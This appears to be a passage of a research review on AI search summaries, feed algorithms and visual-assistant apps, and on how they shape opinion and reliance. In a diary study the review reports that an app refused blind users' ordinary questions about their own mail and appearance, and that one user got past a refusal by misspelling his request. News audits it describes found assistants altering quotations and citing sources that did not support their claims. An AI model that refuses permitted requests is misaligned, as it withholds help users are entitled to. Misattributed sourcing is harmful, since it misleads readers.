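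If the effects fade, that would support *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), which argues that AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to cause lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion. But someone who searches every day may see many summaries with the same slant, and none of these experiments tested repeated exposure. Even a brief effect can matter if the person buys something or votes before it fades.

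The experimenters also chose the search queries. Everyone in the raw milk group saw results for "what should i know about raw milk", whereas a worried parent might search for its dangers and an enthusiast for its benefits. If summaries follow the wording of a query, they may mostly confirm what people already think, and the experiments would exaggerate how often summaries change opinions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) proposes a test of part of this, by giving ten language models politically loaded terms, slanted premises or details about the user and checking whether the models' stances change.

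Participants' answers also had few consequences, since nobody had to drink the milk or pay for the camera. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured actions with higher stakes. In two studies with 14,779 British adults, conversations with AI models had sizable effects on political behavior, including whether people signed real petitions with their names and email addresses. The models had instructions to persuade, so the results show that AI can influence real behavior, but not that an ordinary summary does.

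GPT-4o wrote the summaries in both the search and the history experiments, but people in late 2026 mostly use newer models. A newer model might have a different slant or none, so the 0.10-point shift after a default history summary may not hold for other models. Readers' tendency to give extra weight to what they read first is less likely to have changed.

### Whether readers learned something or were steered

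A changed opinion may be a sound response to evidence. For example, the people who thought worse of raw milk after reading that it can carry *E. coli* may have had a good reason to change their minds.

This defense is harder to make for the search experiment, because the summaries drew only on the results below them, which the control group also had. A careful reader of all twelve results would have learned nothing new from a summary of four of them and should not have changed her mind. But participants spent only about a minute and a half on the page, so they may have learned points from the summary that they would otherwise have skimmed past. They may also have taken it as the search engine's assessment of the whole page, which would be reasonable with an ordinary summary but was mistaken here.

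Some of the influence must still have been steering. Two summaries of the same page moved average attitudes in opposite directions from the same starting point, so they can't both have moved them closer to whatever view the evidence supports. The same applies to the conservative and liberal history summaries when compared with Wikipedia. This argument doesn't depend on knowing the right view of raw milk or strikes, but it doesn't show which of the two summaries did the steering, and it doesn't apply to a default summary that has no opposite.

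To measure how a summary changes opinions, researchers need a neutral baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. The default GPT-4o summary moved opinions 0.10 points to the left compared with Wikipedia, but 0.10 points to the right compared with the liberal summary. Wikipedia is a sensible choice because many people would otherwise read it, but Karell and colleagues say they don't consider any source unbiased. The history experiment also had no group that gave opinions without reading anything, so the Wikipedia text may have shifted its readers' opinions too.

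| Comparison | What a difference shows | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| The same sources without a summary | The effect of adding the summary | Xu and colleagues |
| Another text that people might read | The effect of switching sources | Shu and colleagues |
| The reader's own earlier opinion | How far each new text moved her | Wang and colleagues |
| The original sources in place of the summary | Whether the summary leaves people with a different view from its sources | UC San Diego |

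The last comparison, between people who read the summary and people who studied the originals, comes closest to separating learning from steering, provided that the second group has enough time and a good reason to study them. If both groups end up with the same views, the summary has saved its readers time, but if the groups' views differ, it has probably steered its readers.

But the originals can be slanted too. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries were less politically biased than the news articles they came from. Such a summary would leave its readers with different views from the article's readers, but it would be odd to object to it for steering them away from the article's bias. The comparison should therefore use a broad set of sources from different sides rather than a single article. It also works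 better for kettles than for strikes, because well-informed people with different values can disagree about strikes.

Researchers could also test readers by showing them what the summary left out. Readers who changed their minds for good reasons should keep their new view unless the missing material gives them a reason to drop it, while those who mistook a partial account for a complete one should move back toward their earlier view. The shopping experiment came close to this by following a summary with reviews that contradicted it, and many participants revised their ratings. The debriefing in the writing experiment was a weaker test because it told participants that the assistant was biased without showing them the arguments the assistant had left out. They had a reason to doubt their new opinions but lacked the information to correct them.

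## Field experiments on social media feeds and search engines

The experiments on summaries mostly measured opinions minutes after people read a text the researchers had picked. Field experiments are less controlled. They change the feeds and search pages people already use, often for weeks, while people still choose which accounts to follow and what to search for. This makes them a better test of a claim that has shaped debate about filtering since 2011.

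### The filter bubble

That year Eli Pariser published *The Filter Bubble*, which argued that personalized software guesses what each person wants to see and so surrounds them with views like their own. For this to damage people's beliefs, the software has to favor agreeable content, people have to read more of it as a result, and reading it has to strengthen their opinions or stop those opinions from changing.

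Even what the software favors is uncertain. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) mentions an early study of Google News that found no strong evidence of a filter bubble. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, describes research in which the feed on X (formerly Twitter) promoted posts that clashed with users' own values. The researchers suspect this happens because people reply to posts they dislike. If a ranking formula counts a reply as ten likes, an angry reply raises a post's ranking as much as an admiring one.

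The largest tests of whether feeds affect opinions took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw substantially different content. But over three months, their political knowledge, positions on issues and affective polarization (hostility toward the other party) did not change significantly.

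The chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, it also showed them less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. The experiment therefore compared two filters, each with its own faults, and the effects of some of these changes could have canceled out.

In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of filter bubbles more directly. From late September to late December 2020, they showed some of 23,377 Facebook users less content from sources that shared their politics. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, this did not change the users' political attitudes, and neither did showing people fewer reshared posts.

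Feed algorithms may have more political effect than these experiments suggest. The experiments removed the algorithms from people who had already used them for years, which may not reveal how the algorithms affected those people in the first place.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, and of switching back. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. X had no part in the experiment. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 24% had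 been using the chronological feed and 76% the algorithmic one, which was the default.

Because of random assignment, some people switched the algorithm on and others switched it off. The researchers compared each group with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
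| Prioritizing issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Holding a negative view of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Using X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Following any political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

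Every effect of switching on was statistically significant except the one for following activists, which narrowly missed significance. None of the effects of switching off was significant. The estimates are not very precise. The true effect on views of Zelensky, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 13 points.

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index and found that switching the feed algorithm on moved it 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is about half the attitude shift that followed a one-sided summary on the mock search page, but this shift came from weeks of ordinary use, with content that nobody had designed to persuade participants. Party identification and affective polarization did not change.

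To see how the algorithm changed what people saw, the researchers asked participants to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in the chronological and algorithmic versions of their feed. News organizations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11% in the algorithmic ones, while activists wrote 22% and 27%. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feeds, and liberal posts about 3%. Posts in the algorithmic feeds also had nearly five times as many likes on average, as expected, since the algorithm selects engaging posts.

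Democrats still saw mostly posts from their own side, but the algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%, so their feeds don't look much like a sealed bubble. For Republicans and Independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet the change in opinions seems to have come almost entirely from them. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. If the pattern is real, the extra conservative posts had little effect on Democrats, while a slightly larger share of such posts changed the opinions of people who were already receptive to them.

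### Counting people who ignored their instructions

Some participants didn't stick to their assigned feed. About 85% said they used it always or most of the time, and among those who ran the extension, the researchers confirmed that 89% were on the correct feed.

Dropping participants who stopped using their assigned feed could bias the results. If people who disliked conservative posts were the most likely to give up on the algorithmic feed, those who remained would be more conservative on average, even if the feed had changed nobody's mind. Gauthier and colleagues avoid this with intention-to-treat estimates, which compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it.

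Including people who were told to switch but never did usually dilutes the measured effect somewhat. If 15% of the people told to switch never did, and their views stayed the same, an effect of 8.7 points among those who did switch would appear as 0.85 × 8.7 = 7.4 points. Gauthier and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who complied, and the results were very similar.

### Why switching off may not undo the effect

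Switching off the algorithm moved the index of political opinions 0.02 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If this had reversed the effect of switching the algorithm on, the index would have moved about 0.12 standard deviations in a liberal direction. This half of the experiment had more than three times as many people as the other half, so the estimate is fairly precise, and a reversal of that size is very unlikely.

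The researchers attribute this result to the algorithm's effect on whom people followed. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and once they follow an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed too. At the end of the experiment, these people's chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, though this figure is rough because it comes from the minority who ran the extension. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

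On this account, someone who leaves the algorithmic feed to choose her own sources still sees some that she follows only because the algorithm showed them to her. She chose to follow each one, perhaps for good reasons, but her control over the feed is less valuable because the algorithm had already limited which sources she came across.

This could explain why the experiment's results differ from Meta's. Guess and colleagues only switched algorithms off, and doing that on X had no detectable effect either. Their participants had probably spent years adding friends, groups and pages with the algorithm's help. Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people stopped using Facebook, which removes both the ranking and the accounts they follow. Stopping reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment, it seemed to reduce support for Trump, although the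 result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Following new accounts can't explain all of the change in opinion, however. Only 3.7 percentage points more people followed any conservative account, while 7.4 points more disliked Zelensky. Some of the change must have come from posts that the algorithm inserted, or from extra accounts followed by people who already followed a few. Opinions can also persist after the posts stop. Someone who came to distrust Zelensky in July has no particular reason to reconsider in August just because she no longer sees the posts that persuaded her, so unfollowing the accounts would not restore her old view.

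The experiment did not test persistence directly, because nobody had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from two different groups of people, which is the weakest point in their argument. The 24% who began on the chronological feed had rejected the default, and they were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences did not change the results, but the groups could also differ in unmeasured ways. The researchers name autonomy and a desire for control as possible examples.

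If so, the people whose opinions changed were the ones who had done the most to manage their own feeds. Perhaps they had less practice at discounting what the algorithm showed them. Their preference for chronological feeds may also be more common than their behavior. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, though the heaviest users tend to prefer algorithmic feeds.

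The effect may run in a different direction at other times and places. The experiment covered one platform in one country, several months after Elon Musk bought it and about a year before he endorsed Trump. Walter Quattrociocchi, a researcher who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm amplified whatever was already engaging, which happened to be conservative, and that it could favor other politics elsewhere. Another commenter, Celia Díaz Catalán, noted that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades beyond seven weeks.

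### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching people between feeds changes many things at once, so it can't show which kind of post matters. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only the placement of hostile political posts. Their experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, used a browser extension to reorder each participant's algorithmic feed on X before it appeared. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts expressing at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

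The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants. After three days with an unaltered feed, some participants had hostile posts moved far down their feeds for a week, and others had extra hostile posts added. Each of these two groups had a control group whose feed stayed unaltered. The researchers then asked participants how warmly they felt toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Warmth rose by 2.1 degrees with fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 degrees with more.

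Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. This makes them sound larger than they are, because the rise has been gradual and two degrees out of 100 is a small change. Both estimates were also barely statistically significant. Still, the effects appeared within a week and went in opposite directions, as we would expect if hostile posts are the cause.

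Emotions also changed, but only briefly. In short surveys inside the feed, people reported about five points less anger, out of 100, when the feed contained fewer hostile posts, and about five points more when it contained more. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference. The researchers also found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X, so a company might be able to demote hostile posts without losing much business.

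About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Evidently, most people can't tell from a feed what someone has moved out of it. The experiment didn't measure whether participants' view of the other party became more accurate. If hostile posts make opponents seem worse than they are, demoting those posts makes that view more accurate, but if opponents really are hostile, doing so could make it less accurate.

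*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports on a larger project that tested five alternative ranking algorithms designed to reduce polarization without reducing engagement on Facebook, X and Reddit. Of the 17,095 people who installed its browser extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Dropout on that scale is a recurring problem for independent researchers, who can't change a feed without persuading people to install software.

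### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In a rabbit hole, unlike a filter bubble, recommendations become more extreme with each step. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested both ideas in four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. These were not strictly field experiments, because participants came to the researchers' site, but participants could choose what to watch.

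In the three experiments on filter bubbles, participants watched an assigned video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Either two or three of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched, depending on the participant's group. The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) a week before the session and right after it.

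The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. The share of liberal videos people watched fell by 12 percentage points among conservatives and rose by 6 among liberals. Most effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates in one of the minimum-wage experiments. For scale, Liu and colleagues calculate that a shift of 0.04 in the gun-control experiment would equal 16% of people moving one step on each of five questions.

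This result supports only limited conclusions, because the two systems differed by only one recommendation in four, the average session lasted 23 minutes, and people can have firm opinions about guns. But the experiments were large enough to detect quite small effects, and they did find that moderates who had to start with a conservative video ended up with different opinions from those who started with a liberal one. So the videos could persuade people, but changing the odds of seeing a particular kind of video had no detectable effect in a single sitting.

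For the rabbit-hole experiment, the researchers assigned sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. They had to build these sequences themselves because the real YouTube recommendations they collected did not get more extreme and, if anything, led from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones. Here too they found little sign of the predicted effect on opinions. They don't rule out effects from years of viewing, from earlier versions of YouTube, or on a small number of susceptible people.

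### Effects on what people post

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left the rest of the platform unchanged. If an algorithm mainly affects what people write, the treatment and control groups would both read the affected posts, so comparing the groups would not reveal that effect.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that a ranking system rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply gradually changes for everyone. For example, a politician who notices which posts succeed has a reason to write more like them, and these will also reach people on chronological feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the same limitation about the Meta experiment. It also reports that tweets picked by Twitter's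 engagement-based ranking left readers feeling better about their own political side and worse about the other, compared with tweets from a chronological feed.

This is a plausible reason to think that the experiments underestimate the effects of ranking, but it doesn't establish by how much. Testing it would require changing the ranking for a whole community, including the people who write its posts, and comparing that community with others.

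### Hiding Google's AI Overviews

Google shows summaries called AI Overviews for only some searches. Fortune (2025) reported Pew Research Center data in which 8% of users who saw a summary clicked a traditional link, half the rate of users who didn't see one. But Google doesn't show summaries at random. If they appear mostly for simple questions, people might have clicked less even without them.

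*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) removed this uncertainty with an experiment on 1,065 American Chrome users. For two weeks in early 2026, a browser extension hid the overviews from 374 of them and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw the ordinary page. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown the first group an overview, which happened in about 42% of searches.

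| Measure | Ordinary Google | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, when Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click, when Google produced an overview | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to outside websites per search, when it produced none | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without such a click, when it produced none | 50% | 47% |

The lower half of the table is a check on the method. In searches with no overview to hide, the two groups behaved about the same. Showing an overview, when there was one, cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% in the first draft of the paper and by 39.8% in Agarwal and Sen's later analysis. Showing it did not measurably change how often people clicked on advertisements or searched.

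The drop in clicks came almost entirely from AI overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Overviews lower down made no difference to clicks. But Google may place overviews lower for different kinds of questions, so this doesn't prove that moving a summary down would restore the lost clicks.

More than 95% of people in both groups said they hadn't noticed any change to their search page or weren't sure. A page still looks complete when its summary is removed and its links are moved up. People with and without overviews also gave nearly identical ratings, averaging about 4 out of 5, for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find.

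Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic from publishers without measurably improving users' experience. That fairly describes their survey results, but the survey was a coarse measure. It covered two weeks of searching as a whole, and more than half of those searches had no overview in either group, so someone who saved 20 seconds on a few dozen questions might not rate Google any higher.

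The remaining 295 participants went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched. They clicked on even fewer outside websites, about 0.36 per search, and rated their experience much lower, at around 3 out of 5. Many dropped out or installed other software to get the normal page back, so those who stayed were probably the ones who minded least. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

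Hiding the overviews took effect quickly, unlike switching off the algorithm on X. Google introduced overviews in 2024, so many participants had probably been seeing them for well over a year. Yet without an overview, they clicked almost as often as they did on searches that never had one. Overviews therefore don't seem to have destroyed the habit of opening sources. But the experiment didn't test whether beliefs that people had already picked up from overviews lasted.

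### Less checking or less need to check

The drop in clicks is probably less bad for autonomy than it looks. Opening a source is the obvious way to check a summary, but most of the lost clicks were probably not checks. When a page has no summary, people often have to open a website to get any answer at all. For example, someone who wants to know when a pharmacy closes would open a website to find the time, not to verify it, and an overview that gives the time makes that click unnecessary.

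Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the AI overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. That works out to between 3 and 10 opened citations per 100 overviews, depending on which clicks the total includes. This suggests that readers seldom look at the sources an overview cites, although they can also check it against the ordinary results or what they already know, which this figure doesn't count.

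Whether readers should check sources more often depends on how reliable AI overviews are and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose one overview in 20 contains an error that matters to the reader, and a minute with the source always reveals it. Checking all 20 would take 20 minutes and catch one error, so it is worthwhile only if that error would cause more trouble than spending the 20 minutes. A wrong dose of a medicine would cause that much trouble, while a wrong closing time may not. A reader who checks the dose but not the closing time is therefore managing her inquiry well, even though she clicks on far fewer sources than she used to.

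The experiment can't show whether people are this selective. Agarwal and Sen have not yet reported results by type of question, and they didn't measure whether participants ended up with correct answers, which can't be inferred from satisfaction ratings. Overviews reduced clicks more among people who were comfortable with AI tools, but those people might have trusted too easily or might have been better at getting what they needed. The difference by trust in AI-generated information was smaller and not statistically significant.

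A better test would vary the accuracy of the overviews, or use naturally occurring errors, and measure whether people click links more often when the overview is wrong. If they do, they are noticing signs of error and using the links to check. If they click equally rarely either way, their trust doesn't depend on whether the particular overview is accurate. The experiment could also include searches about pharmacy hours and medicine doses to test whether people check more when more is at stake.

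Even selective readers need sources. Publishers earn money from visits through advertising and subscriptions, and Agarwal and Sen warn that publishers who lose visits have less reason to produce good material. A two-week experiment on individual users can't detect a change in the supply of that material, just as it can't detect one in the supply of social media posts. A person may be right not to open a website today, but if enough people do the same, its publisher may have stopped updating it by the time she needs it to check an overview.

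## What audits and users' accounts show about everyday reliance

A sighted reader who doubts an AI Overview can open the pages it cites, but a blind person who photographs a letter and has an app read it aloud can't compare the result with the paper. Blind and low-vision people have used such apps for about a decade, so they have more experience than most people with relying on a machine's descriptions.

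### Asking an app what is there

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind or low-vision people an app to use for two weeks in late 2024. It worked much like the popular apps Seeing AI and Be My AI. A participant took a photo, GPT-4o described it in one sentence, and the participant could then ask questions about it. Participants kept diaries of what they wanted to know and how far they trusted the result. The researchers, who could see the photos, checked the descriptions and answers for errors.

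The app let people find things out without asking anyone. A Paralympic athlete used it at the gym to make sure her guide dog was still near her treadmill. A potter asked it how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person. A man who had left old furniture outside for a charity photographed the spot to check whether it was gone. About one entry in six contained sensitive material, such as medical or financial papers, which people may not want to show a neighbor.

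| What participants received | Right, or right but incomplete | Contained something false | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description of a photo | 92% | 8% | |
| Answers to all 549 answerable questions | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Answers to the 156 questions about text or graphics | 41% | 35% | 24% |

Descriptions were therefore much more reliable than answers, and the model was weakest at reading. Excluding questions that got no usable answer, 46% of the answers about text or graphics contained something false. The errors were often small and plausible, such as 200 mg for a 100 mg dose or the wrong cooking time. When text was unreadable, the model still tended to give a confident reading.

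These error rates are for a 2024 model, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. The participants were also experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. How people checked its answers is likely to stay relevant longer than the error rates.

### Checking without sight

Asking again is the easiest way to check an answer, but a weak one. The app sent the same photo and the whole conversation to the same model with each new question, so a second answer wasn't independent of the first. When participants asked the app to confirm something, such as whether they were wearing a face mask properly, it answered correctly 68% of the time. A new photo helps if the first was blurred or badly framed, but the model may still misread it.

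Context is a better check when the user knows something about the subject. One man changing a printer cartridge challenged the app's claim that the printer had braille markings. Another discovered during boarding that the app had misread his seat number. But people can also use context to explain an error away. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) observed and interviewed six blind or visually impaired people for *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*. The participants trusted automatic captions a lot, and when a caption didn't fit the rest of a post, they filled in details to reconcile the two. For instance, someone who read "a man on a surfboard" under a post about a wedding might suppose that the couple had married on a beach.

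Users can check some answers by touch or smell, without relying on the app. They can feel whether a box really leans against the wall and often smell whether food has gone off. Touch may also make people more critical of descriptions. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper about blind people who design 3D models, cites an experiment in which exploring images by touch, instead of reading AI captions, made blind participants more skeptical of AI errors. But answers about text, which are the most likely to be false, are also among the hardest to check by other senses, because people can't read ordinary print by touch.

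The remaining way to check the app's answers is to ask a sighted person. One participant asked the app whether his cheese had any blue mold on it and was told no, but a friend who happened to be nearby saw the mold. Services such as Be My Eyes and Aira connect blind people with sighted helpers by live video, but a helper isn't always available and will see whatever the camera shows.

Participants rated their trust in the app's information at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and gave one of the two lowest ratings in fewer than 6% of completed entries. According to Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, participants typically gave low ratings after discovering an error by acting on the information or asking a sighted person. We therefore can't conclude from high ratings that the information was right, since an undetected error would not lower them.

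One woman gradually stopped cross-checking after the app had been right many times. That can be a sensible way to save effort, but it can also cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose an app gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong, and its user checks every answer and catches three quarters of the errors. She ends up with 5 false beliefs. If a newer app gets only 6 out of 100 wrong but she no longer checks, she ends up with 6.

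A tool may also have a good record because people used it for easier tasks. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test of Seeing AI and OrCam, a camera that clips onto glasses. The devices read every word of printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

### Dependence with control

These users depend on other people or machines for much of what sighted people take in at a glance, yet the diaries show them directing their own inquiries. They chose what to photograph, pressed for details, rejected answers that didn't fit, and asked a friend or checked by touch when they had doubts. This supports the view, which Levy and Carter defend, that dependence is compatible with autonomy. It also suggests that this autonomy depends on having some way to check the facts without the app. Users kept control most clearly when they had one,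 and had much less control when they were alone and needed to read a medicine label.

Diaries and interviews with 20 people can show that such practices exist, but not how common they are. *Beyond Being Accurate* also cites research in which blind users sometimes thought AI was more authoritative and reliable than it is. People who think that have less reason to look for a second source.

The company behind the model also had some control over what participants could find out. The app read one man's letter about his salary payments in full but refused to read similar details for another man. A sighted person can read her own mail without depending on a software company's rules. The app told some participants about their own appearance but repeatedly refused to answer one woman's questions about gender and eye color. One participant accidentally got past a refusal by misspelling his request.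 Another found it manipulative when a description called a place a "warm setting", and said the app shouldn't tell her how to feel.

Camera glasses could make checking easier because they leave both hands free to touch things, but the evidence on them is more limited. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a trial in which four blind people completed three paper forms after practice. This is little evidence about months of daily use. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) argues that such devices should increase users' independence and agency without adding burdens, which is a better standard than accuracy alone.

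Users seem to consider how much harm a mistake could do. In a survey reported in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), blind and low-vision people were increasingly adopting AI for captions and questions about images but had more mixed opinions about using it for navigation. That caution makes sense, since a person crossing a road may have no time to check the AI's output.

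### Auditing AI answers about the news

People who read AI summaries of the news are usually in a better position to check them, because they can read the original story. But a summary may give them no reason to look. In December 2024, an iPhone feature that condensed notifications produced a false headline under the BBC's name. It said that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Readers who trusted the BBC had good grounds for believing the headline, though the BBC hadn't written it. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended these summaries for news and entertainment apps.

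An audit looks for such errors systematically, by collecting a product's output and comparing it with the originals. The largest one on news is EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The EBU, or European Broadcasting Union, is an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions that real audiences had asked to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on five criteria:

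- whether the facts and direct quotations were accurate
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it added a point of view that the broadcaster's own story didn't contain
- whether it gave a non-expert enough context

For each criterion, journalists could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and an issue of some kind in 81%.

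Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of the answers and sourcing problems affected 31%, so the 45% figure does not mean that nearly half the answers were false. Gemini raised that figure considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37% and averaged about 34%.

Sourcing errors matter even when a claim is true, because they make it harder for readers to check. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini used a Radio France comedy segment as a news source and altered a quotation from it. The link led to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of this information. A careful reader who clicked it would have noticed that something was wrong, but would not have learned what Radio France had broadcast.

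The choice of questions also affects the rates. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants did worst on fast-moving and disputed stories. The broadcasters also began each question by asking the assistant to use their material where possible, which few ordinary users do. They have a stake in the result, since they compete with AI companies for audiences and use the report to call for more control over their content. The report did not compare the answers with human summaries of the same stories. Journalists would probably have found faults in those too, though surely less often.

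In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in its first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. Companies have since replaced all the models that gave these answers, although Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026. Newer tests suggest the problem persists. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims in circulation. Several models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction.

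Audits like these measure what a system produces, but they can't measure how many readers saw a given error, believed it or realized it was wrong. An error in an answer about tariffs may mislead thousands of people or none, depending on who asks and what else they know.

### Different words, different summaries

An audit can also test whether people who word a question differently get different accounts of the world. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam describe a test of this kind from Australia in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*. For a week in January 2026, they collected the first page of Google results for two topics, "chemtrails" and the 15-minute city. "Chemtrails" is the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret program to change the weather or climate. The 15-minute city is an urban planning idea that some people believe is an elite plot to monitor and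 control residents. The researchers used neutral queries, such as "15-minute cities", and queries that suggested belief in the conspiracy, such as "15 minute city segregation".

The two kinds of query produced notably different AI Overviews, especially for lesser-known conspiracy theories. Most overviews for conspiracy-minded queries rejected the theory, but often just called it misinformation without giving reasons. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The chemtrails overviews did better and rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory. Google had demoted chemtrail material after criticism in 2015, so Kasianenko and colleagues infer that it could do the same for newer theories.

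Different questions can reasonably get different answers, and the 12.5% depends on what the researchers chose to count. Their published example is an overview that says critics of smart cities worry about control and surveillance. That is vague, but many people who don't believe in a conspiracy share the worry. In the ordinary search results, the conspiracy-minded queries also returned YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

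The dependence on wording is still a problem for someone trying to check whether she is mistaken. A Google spokesperson told The Conversation, which first published the researchers' article, that overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". If a worried resident's query assumes a plot, the summary may be based on the same assumption, and she won't see the summary that a neighbor gets from a neutral query. In their toolkit for AI developers, the EBU and BBC list excessive sensitivity to a prompt's wording as a fault. A user can partly correct for it by searching again in neutral terms, but only if she suspects that her first wording mattered. The researchers prepared the audit's queries themselves, so the audit can't show how often real believers search this way or whether the summaries strengthen their beliefs.

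### What people say about checking

Google argued in a Munich court that it warns users about possible errors in its AI overviews and that they can check the answers themselves. According to Kasianenko and colleagues, the court still held the company liable for false claims in the overviews. Surveys can help show whether people do check.

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, surveyed people about AI answers in search results for its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). Of those who had seen such answers, 33% said they always or often clicked the links in them, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. Half said they trusted the answers. Many said they checked answers on subjects such as health and politics against traditional sources.

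People probably click less than they say. If the 33% who chose "always or often" opened a link in half the overviews they saw, they alone would account for about 17 opened citations per 100 overviews. The 2026 browser experiment by Agarwal and Sen recorded between 3 and 10. The two groups aren't directly comparable, since the survey covered several countries and the experiment followed American Chrome users, but the difference is large. People forget what they clicked, and some give the answer that makes them look careful.

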